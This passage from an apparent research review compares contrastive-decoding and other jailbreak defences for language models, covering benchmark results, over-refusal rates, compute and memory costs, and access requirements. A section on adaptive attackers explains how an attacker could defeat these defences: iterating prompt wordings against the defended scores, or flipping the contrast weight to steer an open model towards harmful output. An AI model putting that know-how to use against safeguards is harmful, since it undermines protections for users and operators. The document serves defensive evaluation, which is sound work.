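One pair of figures doesn't fit the main experiment, in which Mistral with the safe prompt answered 83% of AdvBench requests harmlessly. If the second jailbreak turned 41% of those answers harmful, and the other 17% of requests all got harmful answers too, the harmful total would be 51%, but the harmless rate of 44% implies 56%. The jailbreak test may have used different requests or a different baseline prompt. A different baseline could account for part of the gain, but the gain is too large for that to explain all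 of it.

### Why subtraction can weaken a jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues explain the result by saying that the Adversarial Prompt is itself a kind of jailbreak, so subtracting its effect lowers the risk. This leaves out that the user's jailbreak is in both runs. Let *z*⁰ again be the logits without a system prompt, *s* the effect of the safety prompt and *b* the effect of the bad prompt, and let *j* be the effect of the jailbreak. If the effects simply add up, a contrast weight of 0.5 ranks tokens in the same order as

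$$2(z^{0}+s+j) - (z^{0}+b+j) = z^{0} + j + 2s - b$$

The jailbreak keeps its ordinary effect, but the safety prompt now counts twice and the bad prompt pushes the model away from complying. Suppose "Sorry" leads "Sure" by 1 point without any prompt, the safety prompt adds 3 points to that lead, and the jailbreak takes away 6. With the safety prompt alone, "Sorry" trails by 2 points and the model complies. Subtracting an empty negative run puts "Sorry" ahead by 1 point, and the model refuses. A jailbreak that took away 8 points would still succeed, so the subtraction makes the model harder to jailbreak but not immune.

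In practice, the effects probably don't add up so neatly. A jailbreak that makes the model disregard its system prompt shrinks *s*, so doubling it achieves little. If the model already complies under the jailbreak, the bad prompt can hardly make it more compliant, so *b* shrinks as well. Against the most effective jailbreaks, the two runs should produce nearly the same logits, leaving little difference to amplify. Neither group measured how far apart the logits were under attack, and the ACD paper doesn't test which of its two learned prompts produced the gain.

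### An attacker who adapts

Tests with a fixed jailbreak prompt show whether that prompt still works after an operator adds the defence, but not how hard it is to find another one that works.

One person can try many prompts, so their overall chance of success can be much higher than a 2% success rate per prompt. If somebody tried 50 different wordings, each with an independent 2% chance, the probability that at least one would work is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts on the same request aren't independent, so the true figure could be well above or below this. Greedy decoding gives a little protection because repeating the same prompt gives the same answer, but people can still change the wording.

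An attacker who knows about the defence can also run it on an open model and test wordings against the final scores instead of the ordinary ones. Each try takes about twice as much computation, because it needs two runs. Neither ROSE nor ACD has results for this kind of attack, which matters most for a defence whose whole design is public. Someone who has the model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, because reversing the sign of the contrast weight makes the same program steer the model towards the bad prompt.

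### ROSE against seven attacks

*TERM* reports the larger test, comparing its new defence with seven others on three models from 2024. For each defence, the table gives the share of attacks that failed, averaged over seven kinds of attack, and what the defence requires to prepare and run.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Preparation | Second run or model | Speed on Llama-3.1-8B |
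|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 41.4% | 30.3% | None | Neither | About 48 tokens a second |
| Self-CD | 55.0% | 37.6% | 31.6% | None | Second run | Below 45 |
| ROSE | 79.9% | 45.0% | 50.9% | None | Second run | Below 45 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% | 91.7% | 85.9% | Steering vectors | Neither | – |
| *TERM* | 97.0% | 98.4% | 89.3% | Choice of layer | Neither | 45 |

AdaSteer and the new defence both change the model's internal calculations instead of its final logits. AdaSteer adds precomputed vectors. The new defence measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text. When the spread stays unusually wide compared with the prompt, the defence weakens or reverses one layer's contribution. It needs no training, but its developers first had to find a suitable layer in each model by comparing harmful prompts with mathematics problems.

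ROSE placed third of the eight defences on Llama-3.1 and fifth on the other two models. Its results varied even more between attacks. On Qwen2.5, it stopped 99% of one kind of attack and none of another. With ROSE, AIM, the prompt from the ACD test, failed 100% of the time against Llama-3.1, up from 57%, but only 7% of the time against Gemma-2, up from 6%. A good result with one prompt on one model, such as ACD's on Mistral, is therefore a poor guide to results with other prompts and models.

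ROSE's gains on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 are almost identical to those in the AdaSteer paper, so these may be the same measurements and not an independent confirmation. Part of the gain could also come from ROSE's safety prompt and not from the subtraction, since the label "No Defense" suggests that the undefended models ran without a safety prompt.

The Self-CD results are another reason for caution. Self-CD weakens or reverses the effect of a safety prompt, so it should make attacks easier. It did so slightly on Qwen2.5, but on Llama-3.1 it raised the share of failed attacks by 17 percentage points. Perhaps the system prompt used in its runs helped, or some attacks are so sensitive that almost any change to the logits makes them fail. If that sensitivity explains Self-CD's gain, it could also explain some of ROSE's gain on Llama-3.1, and an attacker could undo that part of the gain by adjusting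 the attack.

The same test also measured over-refusal, which the ROSE paper did not. Averaged over the harmless requests in XSTest and OKTest, ROSE raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1 and from 13.7% to 18.3% on Gemma-2, but lowered it from 5.0% to 3.0% on Qwen2.5. The developers of the winning method produced the whole ranking. They used the same attack prompts on the defended and undefended models, and left attacks that adapt to the defence or unfold over several messages to future work.

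### What rival methods need

Zhong and colleagues compared ROSE with two alternatives on Alpaca-7B. Self-correction uses extra instructions to ask the model for a safer answer and needs no access to logits. Amateur-model contrastive decoding subtracts a smaller model's scores. For the smaller model, they used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, which they trained on the same instructions as Alpaca. ROSE beat both alternatives by a wide margin on DangerousQA, Do-Not-Answer and CValues.

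Neither rival defence was especially strong. Self-correction requires a model to understand and follow another instruction, which a small model like Alpaca may do poorly. TinyLlama was a less capable amateur model but not a deliberately more harmful one, so subtracting its scores mostly favours whatever a larger model does better. A toxic model like the one in DExperts would have been a stronger rival, though it would have needed training and extra memory.

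Zhang and colleagues later compared ACD with four other defences. Self-Reminder adds text that reminds the model to behave responsibly, and In-Context Defense (ICD) adds examples of refusals. (The paper once expands ICD as "Instructive Decoding", but the comparison is with In-Context Defense.) The other two are safety tuning and SafeDecoding, which trains a safer copy of the model and contrasts it with the original.

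None of the requests in this comparison used jailbreak prompts. The table shows harmless rates averaged over AdvBench, Malicious Instruct and HarmfulQA, and includes two results from earlier tests on the same models and benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-2-uncensored | Llama-3-uncensored | Training | Extra model | Runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt only | 46.3% | 72.3% | None | No | One |
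| Self-Reminder | 60.7% | 85.0% | None | No | One |
| In-Context Defense | 70.7% | 86.0% | None | No | One |
| SafeDecoding | 76.0% | 92.0% | A safer copy | Yes | Two while contrasting |
| Safety tuning | 83.7% | 93.7% | The model itself | No | One |
| Safe prompt against no system prompt | 87.7% | 91.0% | None | No | Two |
| ACD | 94.7% | 99.3% | Prompts only, a few minutes | No | Two |

ACD's lead over safety tuning is about four standard errors on each model, so it isn't due to chance. The lead may partly come from training ACD on the kind of refusal that the judge scores highly, and safety tuning on better examples might have narrowed the gap.

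The second-last row is arguably more useful to an operator. Subtracting a run with no system prompt did about as well as safety tuning on these requests, without any training. Safety tuning takes a lot of computation at the start and none afterwards, while the subtraction needs no preparation but adds a second run to every answer. The subtraction probably takes less computation in total for a model that answers a few thousand questions, but safety tuning takes less for one that answers millions.

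In-Context Defense's results varied the most across benchmarks. With Llama-2-uncensored, it scored 90% on AdvBench but only 45% on HarmfulQA, so a comparison on AdvBench alone would have made it look nearly as good as ACD.

Zhang and colleagues attribute SafeDecoding's weaker results to its reliance on the original model's safety training. If that model has had little, its safer copy won't be safe enough to provide a strong contrast. They also note that SafeDecoding is designed to stop jailbreaks, which this test didn't include, and describe its results against them as excellent. The choice of models and requests therefore favours ACD.

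SafeDecoding, which requires training a second copy of the model, did less well in an independent test under attack. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) tried it on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. On the 7-billion-parameter version, SafeDecoding raised the overall defence score from 0.31 to 0.46, the same as a short reminder in the prompt to act responsibly. On the 13-billion-parameter version, SafeDecoding reached 0.51 and the reminder 0.53. Fine-tuning did better than either, scoring 0.57 and 0.62 on the two versions.

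*SoK* (2026), a survey with its own tests, shows that these methods do little for a model that is already safe. Without a defence, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 2.5% of XSTest's unsafe requests and refused 8.0% of the harmless ones. With SafeDecoding, it complied with 4.5% and refused 6.4%, and with Self-Reminder the figures were 2.0% and 22.0%. Prompt Guard, a filter that screens incoming prompts, blocked all nine kinds of jailbreak attack, but it also blocked every harmless request in XSTest.

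Zhao and colleagues describe the requirements of several other methods that steer the model during decoding. Proxy Tuning adds the difference between a small model with safety training and the same model without it, so it needs two extra models. ARGS uses a reward model, trained to score the quality of text, to rate the most likely next tokens at every step. RAIN needs no other model, but it searches through possible continuations and has the model evaluate them, which Zhao and colleagues consider too slow for practical use. The conference version adds OPAD, a 2025 method that guides decoding with written principles and also needs no extra model or fine-tuning. OPAD would be a natural rival for ROSE and ACD, but Zhang and colleagues only list it and don't test it.

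### Two runs for every token

Zhong and colleagues' pseudo-code for ROSE performs the two runs one after the other, which roughly doubles the waiting time. An operator can avoid most of that delay by putting both runs in one batch. A graphics processor generating text for a single user spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and with batching it reads them only once for both runs.

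This helps less on a busy server, which already combines many users' requests in each batch. A second run for each user takes a place in the batch that another user's request could have filled, so in the worst case the same hardware serves half as many people. Depending on how the operator uses the model, doubling the computation can mean anything from a slight delay to twice the hardware bill.

Memory use also rises because each run stores its own vectors for every token it has read, although both runs share the model's weights. Storing these vectors avoids processing the whole text again at each step. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at the usual precision, they take about half a megabyte per token (two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, at two bytes per number). A conversation of 4,000 tokens therefore needs about 2 gigabytes for the normal run and another 2 for the negative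 run.

The two runs can't share these vectors, even though the conversation is identical. Each run starts with a different system prompt, and the stored vectors for each later token depend on everything before it. An operator can compute the vectors for the two system prompts once and reuse them for every user, but the model still has to process everything after them twice. This adds little computation for a short question and a lot for a long document.

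Few measurements of the slowdown have been published. On one A100 graphics processor, Llama-3.1-8B produced 45 tokens a second with the defence from *TERM*, which was 94.3% of its normal speed. ROSE and Self-CD were both slower. If ROSE performs its two runs in sequence, it should produce about 24 tokens a second on that processor.

The extra computation could instead be used to run a larger model. Generating text with a 13-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as running a 7-billion-parameter model twice, and Zhong and colleagues report results for both.

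| Test | Alpaca-7B with ROSE | Alpaca-13B, ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 76.50 | 71.50 |
| HarmfulQA | 75.46 | 60.31 |
| XSTest, unsafe | 88.00 | 74.50 |
| CValues | 72.49 | 83.24 |

The second run was the better use of computation for preventing harmful written answers, but the larger model scored almost 11 points higher at choosing the more responsible option in multiple-choice questions. The larger model would presumably also be better at most ordinary tasks, though it needs nearly twice the memory for its weights.

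Contrasting only the first part of an answer would require the least extra computation. Most of the steering usually happens there, and AdaCD is already limited to the first few steps. Contrasting 20 tokens of a 500-token answer would add 4% to the generation work, plus the work of processing the request a second time. However, the model might start with an apology and then help anyway, which ACD's Adversarial Prompt could discourage only while the second run continues. The ROSE and ACD papers don't report results for stopping the contrast early.

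### Who can use these methods

To subtract one set of logits from another, a program needs the score of every token from both runs. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few top tokens. If "Sorry" is near the top of one list and missing from the other, its score in the second run is unknown, and the program can't calculate the difference. The program would also have to send a new request for every token, since each choice depends on the combined scores.

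ACD requires more access, because it also needs the embedding layer, and training its prompts requires gradients through the model. In practice, both methods are for people who run an open model themselves or for the company that owns a closed one. A customer of that company can use Self-Reminder or a better system prompt, which need only text, but only the provider can apply methods that work on the logits.

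### Newer models and reasoning models

Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 are no longer recent, and the test in *TERM* did not apply ROSE to newer models. It did include several newer models without any added defence, and their results give an idea of how much room for improvement remains.

| Model without added defence | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% |
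| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.6% |

A method like ROSE could still help the first three models considerably, but on Qwen3.5-9B it could prevent at most one attack in twenty. Some of these scores are hard to interpret. On one kind of attack, all three older models failed every time without a defence, while the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, resisted 95% of the time. Either the small model didn't understand the request well enough to do harm, or the two sets of results are not comparable.

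A safety prompt without subtraction can also make these models much safer. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on AdvBench requests under jailbreak attacks, both in ordinary mode and in reasoning mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The better of two kinds of safety prompt raised the safety rate from 75.6% to 98.8% in ordinary mode and from 52.0% to 90.8% in reasoning mode. Subtraction could add at most 1.2 points in ordinary mode but 9.2 in reasoning mode, so reasoning models may be the more interesting place to try it.

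There seem to be no published tests of ROSE or ACD on reasoning models. The closest results are for Self-CD and AdaCD on Qwen3-8B, and they concern the balance between correct and mistaken refusals more than resistance to attack.

The subtraction's effect on a reasoning model is hard to predict. An ordinary chatbot's first few words often determine whether it refuses, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before that is settled. By then both runs contain the same reasoning, and if it already leans towards compliance, the prompts may have little influence left. But a contrast that changes the reasoning early on could change everything that follows. The second run would also have to process all of the reasoning, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens before a one-line refusal would process them twice.
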